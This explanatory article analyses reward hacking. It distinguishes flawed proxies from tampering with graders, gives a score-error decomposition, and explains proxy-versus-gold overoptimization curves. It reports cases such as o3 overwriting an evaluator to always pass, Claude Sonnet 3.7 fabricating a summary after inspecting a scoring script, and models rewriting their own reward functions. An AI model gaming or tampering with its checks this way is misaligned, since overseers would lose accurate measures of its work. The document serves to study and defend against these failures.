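# How to tell whether a reward hack comes from a flawed proxy or from manipulated measurement

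## Rewards, graders and what an observed reward hack is

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an AI system earns a high score without achieving what the designers of the score wanted. It has two main causes. In proxy divergence, the grader works as built but rewards the wrong thing. In measurement manipulation, or tampering, the system interferes with the grader, its inputs or its records, so that the recorded score differs from the one an intact grader would have given. In both cases bad work gets a high score, and investigators often have little more than that score and a record of what the system did.

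### How training uses a score

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward instead of from worked answers. The model being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output or action. In each round of training, the policy makes several attempts at a task, a *grader* scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same prompt.

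The adjustment does not depend on how an attempt got its score. If seven of eight attempts at a programming problem fail the tests and the eighth passes by deleting the tests, the algorithm makes deletion more likely, just as it would for a correct solution.

Strong training toward one score can also damage abilities the model had before, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimization. Many recipes therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the *reference model*, the model as it stood before this stage. In the standard objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number the developers choose. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution π has moved from the reference distribution:

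$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a model doing a coding task either edits the tests or makes an honest attempt, and that the reference model edits the tests 10% of the time and the trained policy 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. (With no change it would be 0.) If an edited test always scores 1 and an honest attempt scores 0.5 on average, the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.95, a gain of 0.40. A penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts 0.18, so cheating still gives a net gain of about 0.22. The divergence also doesn't measure whether the change was good, since a policy that went from 10% to 90% on a legitimate technique would have the same divergence of 1.76.

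### What can serve as a grader

For mathematics and code, the grader can be a program, such as a test suite that runs the submitted code or a checker that compares an answer with a known solution. These checks are exact but narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that evaluates only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

When a program can't judge a response, developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and use its output as the score. The reward model learns raters' habits along with their judgment, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise the score by itself.

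A language model can also act as judge, usually with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication and −2 for unexplained jargon. An answer recommends urgent care, asks nothing and uses jargon, so it totals 3 points. For a set of medical tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) divides the total by the maximum possible, here 8, which gives 0.375. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the combined size of all the weights, which gives 5 out of 10, or 0.5. So even if the judge makes no mistakes, the designers still have to choose what the score means.

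People can score work directly, and for robots the score may rest on a physical sensor such as a camera. In a 2017 experiment that combined the two, researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp objects while people judged its success on a screen. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it seemed to be holding the object from the raters' single viewpoint. The experimenters added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

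All of these graders differ from the standard the designers have in mind, and it is hard to predict how well one will work in training. Plesner and colleagues measured how closely cheap language-model judges agreed with expensive ones on a fixed set of answers, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B scored 0.76 and produced one of the best trained policies. Qwen3 8B, acting as judge of its own training, also scored about 0.76, but its policy ended up worse than the untrained model, for reasons the experiment did not establish. Agreement on fixed answers is a limited guide when the policy's answers keep changing in response to the judge.

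### A boat that circles and a test that always passes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known reward hack in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent OpenAI trained on the game found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

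METR, a research group that evaluates new AI models, tested OpenAI's model o3 as a coding agent by asking it to write programs that solve contest problems. In an example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 submitted a trivial program and replaced the function that evaluates submissions with one that always reports success.

People call both of these reward hacks, but a repair for one would not fix the other. The boat's score counter was accurate throughout, but the game awarded points for the wrong thing. The boat would still have circled if OpenAI had locked every file in the game, and the remedy is to reward progress around the course. Better or additional tests would not help with the coding agent, because they would also come back as passes. The remedy in that case is to run the evaluator somewhere the agent cannot write to.

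Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish a flawed reward, which requires changing what earns reward, from a badly constrained environment, which requires fixing bugs or enforcing limits. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environment together define the task. One system can also exploit both kinds of flaw. Agents playing StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy shields, and they learned to let the shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. After the researchers patched that exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

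### What an observer has to go on

An outside observer usually has a score and a transcript of the model's actions, which may include its written reasoning. A developer may also have checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and logs of which outputs earned which rewards. Anyone with the model's parameters can also record its *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict some property, such as whether the text describes a test.

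The score is the weakest of these because, on a pass-or-fail task, an honest solution and a rewritten test both get a 1. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, encountered this problem while preparing training data. In their task, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that hits a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed. Of the 15,599 they kept, about 1.2%, or nearly 190, were cheats. The researchers could count them only because they could also check each expression against the original problem, and few real tasks allow such an easy second check.

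On tasks with no maximum score, an implausibly high score is a reason to examine the run more closely. METR used this method on some of its tasks and had a language model screen the transcripts on others. When it tried both on one set of runs by an earlier Claude model, both methods caught two cheating runs, screening alone caught two more, and the high-score method alone caught one. METR also found that it can take specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimization from a brittle hack, even with the transcript.

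How evaluators read the transcripts can then decide the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Its definition of cheating was broad, covering any use of bugs in the test environment and any strategy the task disallowed. A count of "cheating" therefore combines extracting a hidden answer, which leaves the grader untouched, with overwriting the evaluator.

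### Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a stated task

The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous about which score the model is exploiting. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates two phenomena. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, the model learns during training to earn high reward through a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Establishing this requires the trained model, the reward it trained on and some idea of the reward the developers wanted. *Task gaming* is cheating on a task stated in the prompt, and a single transcript can show it.

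This distinction is separate from the one between proxy divergence and tampering. The boat exploited its training reward with the score counter intact, while some of Khalifa and colleagues' models exploited theirs by rewriting the test file. Task gaming also takes both forms. o3 tampered with the measurement by replacing METR's evaluator. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a case without tampering, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. The model opened the scoring script, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article, leaving the script unchanged.

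Misspecified-reward exploitation can occur without cheating on any task. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Stronger evidence came from a comparison that only OpenAI could have run, using its training records. It compared outputs on the same problems with and without the creature words, and the personality reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

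According to the LessWrong essay, models can also learn to game tasks from training on documents about reward hacking, or even from training in which every outcome label is correct. METR takes cheating on its tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, because the model receives no reward for its score on those tests. The essay's author replies in the comments that this is one plausible cause among several, since sound training might have taught the model persistence, which then led it to cheat. The author is right that the evaluation alone can't settle the cause, so a claim about what training rewarded needs evidence from training.

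Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The later model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning raises the rate of cheating, though some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat at all. It doesn't show that training rewarded cheating, and the researchers leave open whether the models had gamed similar tasks in training or had generalized from harmless reasoning.

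Records from the training run are more direct. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including a plan to "circumvent verify to always return true". Khalifa and colleagues logged both the test result and the true correctness of each answer as training proceeded. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, although all eight had the same open test file. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on the o4-mini solutions, 1.2% of which were cheats, before reinforcement learning. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96.3% of problems after reinforcement learning. The exploitable reward was necessary for that outcome, but the model had first learned to cheat from the fine-tuning examples.

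A test of the starting model also cannot replace the log. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that when hacking began depended on the training recipe and chance, as well as on the model's initial tendency to hack.

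## The two causes defined, and how to split the gap between them

The labels "proxy divergence" and "measurement manipulation" are useful only if two investigators with the same evidence would choose the same one. Three papers by DeepMind researchers, published between 2018 and 2021, contain most of the material for a workable definition.

### Gaming and tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) divides reward hacking by the source of the loophole. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a reward function that mistakenly gives high reward to undesired behavior. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might tamper with the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observation that the model scores, the code that runs the model, or the memory register that holds the resulting number.

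Leike and colleagues' example of tampering is Super Mario World, where certain sequences of moves make the machine run arbitrary code. An agent could in theory use these moves to write itself a higher score. They considered such examples somewhat contrived at the time, but o3 did much the same when it replaced METR's evaluation function.

An agent can fool a reward model by finding *adversarial inputs*, which exploit quirks in what a neural network has learned. Leike and colleagues class this as gaming. The reward model runs as built but gets the answer wrong, so fooling it doesn't by itself count as tampering.

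They separate gaming from tampering because the repairs may differ, as with the boat and the coding agent. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but tampering may require the designers to protect the hardware, the software and the training feedback.

### Intended and implemented rewards

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put tampering in mathematical form. They write the reward as a function R of the state of the world S, with adjustable parameters Θ. The *implemented* parameters Θₜ are those in force at time t. The *intended* parameters Θ* are those that would reward the task the designers want. The agent observes the reward on the left, and the designers care about the one on the right:

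$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad R^{*}_t = R(S_t;\Theta_{*})$$

Designers rely on certain conditions to make the implemented reward function match the intended one, such as the agent not changing the source code or avoiding corrections. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent influences the implemented reward function by breaking one of these conditions.

The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the implemented reward initially favors rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting the user's square. Two other squares flip the sign of the reward whenever the agent stands on them, one for rocks and the other for diamonds. The agent gets the most observed reward by making both signs positive and pushing everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3,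 while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

In *input tampering*, the reward function is unchanged but receives false information. A variant of the grid rewards the agent for the diamonds it can see in the goal area, and some squares add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

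Everitt and colleagues state that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", since it makes an unaltered reward function give the wrong reward. These statements are hard to reconcile, but their discussion does offer a way to separate input tampering from other gaming. An agent that tampers with inputs changes the relationship between the task-relevant facts and the information the reward function receives, while an agent that enters a state with a mistakenly high reward does not. Input tampering therefore belongs with manipulation, because the remedy is to protect that information.

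The grid also shows that an agent can tamper without altering the reward function. Suppose it walks around the user, keeps the original faulty reward and pushes in the two rocks. It observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is −2. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering, because the designers were relying on the agent not to avoid the user. Someone who took the faulty function to be the intact grader would instead call the whole gap of 4 proxy divergence. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard description of states, actions and rewards isn't enough to identify reward-function tampering. The designers must also say which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions the agent must respect. The "intact" grader is then the grader as it would be if the agent had respected those conditions, with any planned corrections in place.

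### True feedback that may not arrive

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, model a correct score that can change before it reaches the agent. They build on *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which had already separated true reward from observed reward. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the usual description of an agent whose actions move it from one state to the next. At each step the agent acts and sends a query K, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is just the action it took. A feedback function δ produces the true feedback D. A *corruption function* c then turns D into the observed feedback, written with a tilde:

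$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

The corruption function c depends on the new state, which the agent's last action helped to produce, so the agent can influence the score it receives. If c always returns D unchanged, the agent has no such influence and the model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Kumar and colleagues then name the two assumptions about feedback that underlie ordinary reinforcement learning. Feedback is *secure* if the agent observes what the designer's feedback function produced, and *accurate* if that function represents what the designer wants. Tampering problems arise when feedback is insecure, and gaming problems when it is inaccurate. The researchers assume accuracy throughout to study security alone, including in a simulated world where agents can physically disturb their own reward signal.

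They also point out that rewriting the function that computes the feedback is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same numbers either way. An investigator can therefore measure how far manipulation moved a score before identifying which file, sensor or register the agent interfered with.

### The definitions and the score identity

Three numbers describe any piece of work. The *observed score* is the score recorded. The *clean score* is the score the same work would get from the intact grader with intact inputs. The *intended value* is how good the work is by the standard the designers had in mind.

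*Proxy divergence* is then a gap between clean score and intended value. *Measurement manipulation* is a gap between observed score and clean score that the policy causes through its effect on the grader, its inputs or its records. The two gaps add up to the total error in the score:

$$\text{observed} - \text{intended} = (\text{observed} - \text{clean}) + (\text{clean} - \text{intended})$$

This form of the identity is new here, though it does little more than combine Kumar and colleagues' two assumptions. The arithmetic is trivial because the clean score cancels out, but measuring the clean score takes work.

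Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks, each marked 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and its mean observed score is 0.92. Investigators copy the submitted programs into a fresh environment, run the original tests there and get a mean clean score of 0.70. Experts then read the programs and judge 55 of them correct, for a mean intended value of 0.55. The observed score overstates the agent's work by 0.37, of which 0.22 is manipulation and 0.15 is proxy divergence. Locking the grader would lower the mean score of these same programs to 0.70, but removing the other 0.15 would require better tests.

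These figures describe work the agent has already done. If the developers lock the grader and retrain, the new policy may exploit the tests more, so 0.15 doesn't predict how much proxy divergence would remain.

Observed and clean scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a crashed server or a test that fails at random. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working, and they recommend comparing the amount of corruption with that under a baseline agent. If an agent known to be honest shows a gap of 0.02 on the same tasks, about 0.20 of the 0.22 gap can be attributed to the policy.

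The other condition is that the clean score and the intended value must use the same scale before an investigator can subtract one from the other. Observed and clean scores come from the same grader, so an investigator can always subtract those. The clean score and intended value share a scale when both are recorded as passes and fails. But if a reward model outputs 7.3 for one answer and 5.1 for another, an investigator has to work out how those numbers correspond to an expert's marks out of ten before subtracting the marks from them.

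### Why the split must be made task by task

The averages above are compatible with many different histories. One of them is:

| Tasks | Observed | Clean | Intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A correct program passes |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A wrong program passes the intact tests |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A wrong program fails the intact tests, but the agent's edit records a pass |
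| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The intact tests wrongly reject a correct program, but the agent's edit records a pass |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A correct program would pass, but the agent's edit crashes the grader |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A wrong program fails |

The agent's interference turned fails into passes on 25 tasks and passes into fails on 3, but the average shows only the difference, 22. Similarly, the intact tests passed 20 wrong programs and failed 5 correct ones, and the average shows only 15. A grader that made equal numbers of errors in both directions would show no proxy divergence on average, however many errors it made.

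The terms can also cancel within a single task. On each of the five tasks where the agent overrode tests that wrongly rejected its program, manipulation is +1, proxy divergence is −1 and the total error is 0. Someone who compared only the recorded scores with the experts' verdicts would miss the tampering on all five.

One hack can contribute to both terms. Suppose the score is the share of ten tests passed, and an agent writes a useless program that hard-codes the answers to six tests and edits the other four so that they always pass. The observed score is 1, the clean score is 0.6 and the intended value is 0, so manipulation accounts for 0.4 of the gap and proxy divergence for 0.6. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an economy and earns reward for good economic indicators. It might influence survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment doesn't.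 They add that even a long list of accurately measured indicators would probably leave out something important, which the AI would then be likely to sacrifice.

Sometimes either flaw alone would have produced the error. Suppose that on some of the 20 tasks where a wrong program passed the intact tests, the agent had also replaced the evaluator. The observed and clean scores are both 1 on those tasks, so the identity counts the whole error as proxy divergence. If the developers then improve the tests so that the wrong programs fail, the clean score drops to 0 but the replaced evaluator still reports a pass, and the identity counts the same error as manipulation. The identity measures only how much interference changed the score under the current tests, so a separate record is needed to show whether the agent interfered at all.

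### Whether tampering is just another bad reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, doubt that the boundary is sharp. Their own definition doesn't mention a grader. It compares two reward functions, a proxy and a true one, using J(π), the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The pair is *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy total and lowers the true one:

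$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the latter. If it earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never reverses the owner's preferences, even though it ignores the kitchen. This makes the proxy and the owner's true reward an unhackable pair. Such pairs are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

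Tampering is a special case of this definition, in which the corrupted reward is the proxy and the uncorrupted reward is the true one. Skalse and colleagues add that a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of tampering if the effects of tampering appear in the state. They therefore call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise".

Their argument assumes that the state can include the grader, which is true because test files, cameras and memory are all parts of the world. It also assumes that a reward function over such states can give a low value to every state in which the agent has altered the grader, and mathematically such a function does exist.

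Assigning a low value to an act does not necessarily prohibit it, because training responds only to the reward the agent receives. Suppose the designers subtract 10 points for editing the test file, but the agent can overwrite the code that subtracts them. An agent that overwrites this code first can edit the test file without penalty.

Everitt and colleagues find the same limit for a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Such a function can in principle rule out input tampering, because it can give reward only while the agent follows a policy that reliably does the task. It can't in general rule out reward-function tampering, because it can't penalize the agent once another function has replaced it.

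A rule against tampering is therefore reliable only if the score reaches the training algorithm through a channel the agent can't alter. Building that channel doesn't improve the reward itself, which is a separate job. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyze an agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which affect its score. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unscored aspects than its designers would choose. This result holds even if the agent never tampers with the evaluation.

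In practice the repairs overlap somewhat. Designers can train a detector to spot tampering and subtract reward when it fires, which addresses manipulation by changing the reward. Kumar and colleagues note that this works only if the detector catches every form of tampering, and the penalty still has to pass through the channel it is meant to protect.

Skalse and colleagues are still right that one definition of failure can cover both causes, and that the line between them is partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues' survey similarly uses a single "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy reward, to cover everything from flattery to evaluator tampering. If the proxy reward is the recorded score, this gap is the total error from the identity with its sign reversed. It is a reasonable measure for studying how hacking grows, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to rewrite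 the tests or protect them from tampering.

The survey sorts hacks by what they exploit, and its "environment" class groups camera-angle tricks with rewritten tests. The simulated claw that hovered in front of its camera shows why that is debatable. The camera and the raters both worked normally, which suggests proxy divergence. But by moving between the lens and the object, the claw broke the usual link between looking like a grasp and being one, which is how Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering. On their definition, the classification depends on whether the designers meant to allow the claw in that position. If nobody specified which positions were allowed, the case has no settled answer. Text that subverts a language-model judge raises a similar problem, because the same words are both the work being judged and the means of interfering with the judge.

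### What the policy knows is a separate question

Neither definition depends on what the agent knows or wants, even though "tampering" sounds deliberate and "gaming" sounds like a habit. Either cause can arise with or without a model of the grader, meaning an internal representation of how the work is scored.

Evolutionary programs, which make random changes and keep the variants that score best, provide clear examples of proxy divergence. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

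In other experiments from the same collection, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched target files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken received perfect scores at once. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test function gave full marks to that program and all its peers. This was manipulation that arose through random variation. Because it can also change the scores of programs that didn't interfere with anything, investigators need a clean score even for runs whose own transcripts show no interference.

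| | No model of the grader | Uses information about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy divergence** | GenProg's sorting program returns an empty list | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reads a scoring script that checks only format, then invents a summary |
| **Measurement manipulation** | An evolved program deletes the files that hold the correct answers | o3 replaces the function that evaluates its submission |

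Reinforcement learning can also produce what the left-hand column describes, because it reinforces deleting a test as readily as writing a correct solution. The policy doesn't need to represent the test as a test for this to happen.

The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models look like a habit of this kind that came from a flawed proxy. The reward favored creature words only when the "Nerdy" personality was on, but OpenAI found that goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off. A policy tracking the reward would not be expected to mention goblins where they weren't rewarded. This evidence is only suggestive, because a policy that had learned about the reward could also have carried the habit over.

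The right-hand column is harder to fill with confidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions in under 1% of trials in environments held out from training, although they had not been trained to do so. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behavior or the concern. The review cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally. The edit alone also doesn't show whether the models understood that the file they edited determined their reward or had learned a general habit of editing whatever kept them from passing.

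Proxy divergence can involve a very detailed understanding of the grader. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a hypothetical model that cares about reward for its own sake, works out how training assigns it, and flatters the raters because they reward flattery. The essay's author knew of no observed case. Such a model would not tamper with the grader, so its hack would be pure proxy divergence under the definitions above.

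Some writers classify reward hacks mainly by motive instead. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended solutions to a task. It puts both overwriting the reward function and searching for the input that a particular reward model scores highest in the first category. These two examples have different causes, because the search exploits a reward model that works as built, while overwriting bypasses the original reward function. The essay's distinction is useful for predicting what a system will do in a new setting, but not for working out what a developer needs to repair.

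Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability, agents move from gaming an evaluation to actively degrading it. But the deleted target files show that manipulation itself doesn't require such a threshold, since a blind search can find it by chance if the grader is exposed. More capable agents may well tamper more often or get past better protection, but tampering alone is weak evidence of sophistication.

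Blind selection can even produce policies that respond to being tested. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop copying. The system correctly measured what the organisms did during the test, so this was proxy divergence. After Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them still passed the test.

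## What curves of proxy score against gold score can and cannot show

A rising score during training may reflect better work or better exploitation of the grader. Developers can check which by rescoring the same outputs with a gold evaluator, a stronger evaluator that stands in for the intended value and is not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, training is rewarding something other than good work.

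### Drawing the curves

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save checkpoints at intervals during training, including the starting model.
2. Have each checkpoint answer the same set of prompts, kept out of training.
3. Score every answer twice, with the training grader and with the gold evaluator.
4. Estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model. For each sampled answer, divide its probability under the checkpoint by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average the results.
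5. Plot both average scores against the square root of the KL divergence.

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The policy that went from editing tests 10% of the time to 90% has a divergence of 1.76, so it would be plotted at 1.33 on a square-root axis.

The same plot works for *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. The model generates n answers, and the one the grader scores highest becomes the output, so a larger n means stronger optimization. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

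### The synthetic experiment behind the method

Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every point on these curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

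The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both differ by method and can vary with the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The researchers chose the best-of-n form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold near that point.

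The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β). With made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. The gain drops to 0.75 at d = 3 and to 0 at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

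With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

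"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did to reach similar scores. The horizontal axis, d, is the square root of that divergence. It is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints of one method, but a policy at d = 5 from one method has not necessarily been optimized more than a policy at d = 3 from another.

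A gap between the curves can also open before any recognizable exploit appears. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer selected for a proxy score 2 points above average has an expected gold score only 1 point above average, because random error accounts for half of those 2 points on average. The gold score still rises under these conditions, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to the proxy misjudging kinds of answer that were absent from its training data.

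The gold score can itself differ from human judgment, as one question from their experiment shows. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one the proxy ranked highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, though individual questions are noisier than the averages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

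### Later versions of the curve

*Direct alignment algorithms* train the policy without a reward model, using a fixed set of comparisons to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three of these algorithms to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

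Performance again rose and then fell, and in runs that allowed more divergence it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular equation describing it.

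Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to answers that no comparison covers. Suppose the data contain one vote for answer A over B and one for B over A. The training objective then only requires the policy to keep the original ratio between the probabilities of A and B. The policy can meet that requirement equally well while putting nearly all its probability on a third answer that nobody has judged. The gold score falls even though this kind of training runs no grader that the policy could tamper with.

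Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume a large set of possible answers whose gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of these answers is relevant. The policy is trained on M comparisons, and its KL divergence from the starting policy, which contains no information about the scores, can be at most K.

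Two limits then apply to its average gain. The first comes from the divergence: for any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the choice of t that makes this smallest gives σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Even picking the best of those relevant answers gains only about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). With a small adjustment for prompts that have no relevant answers, the two limits combine into

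$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

For example, if σ = 1 and p = 0.01, 30,000 comparisons can support a divergence of about 6.4 and a gain of at most 3.58. With ten times as many comparisons, the divergence rises only to 8.7 and the maximum gain to 4.17. The KL budget should therefore be set separately for each dataset and grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible policy. A real policy that optimizes an imperfect proxy beyond the budget can still lose what it gained.

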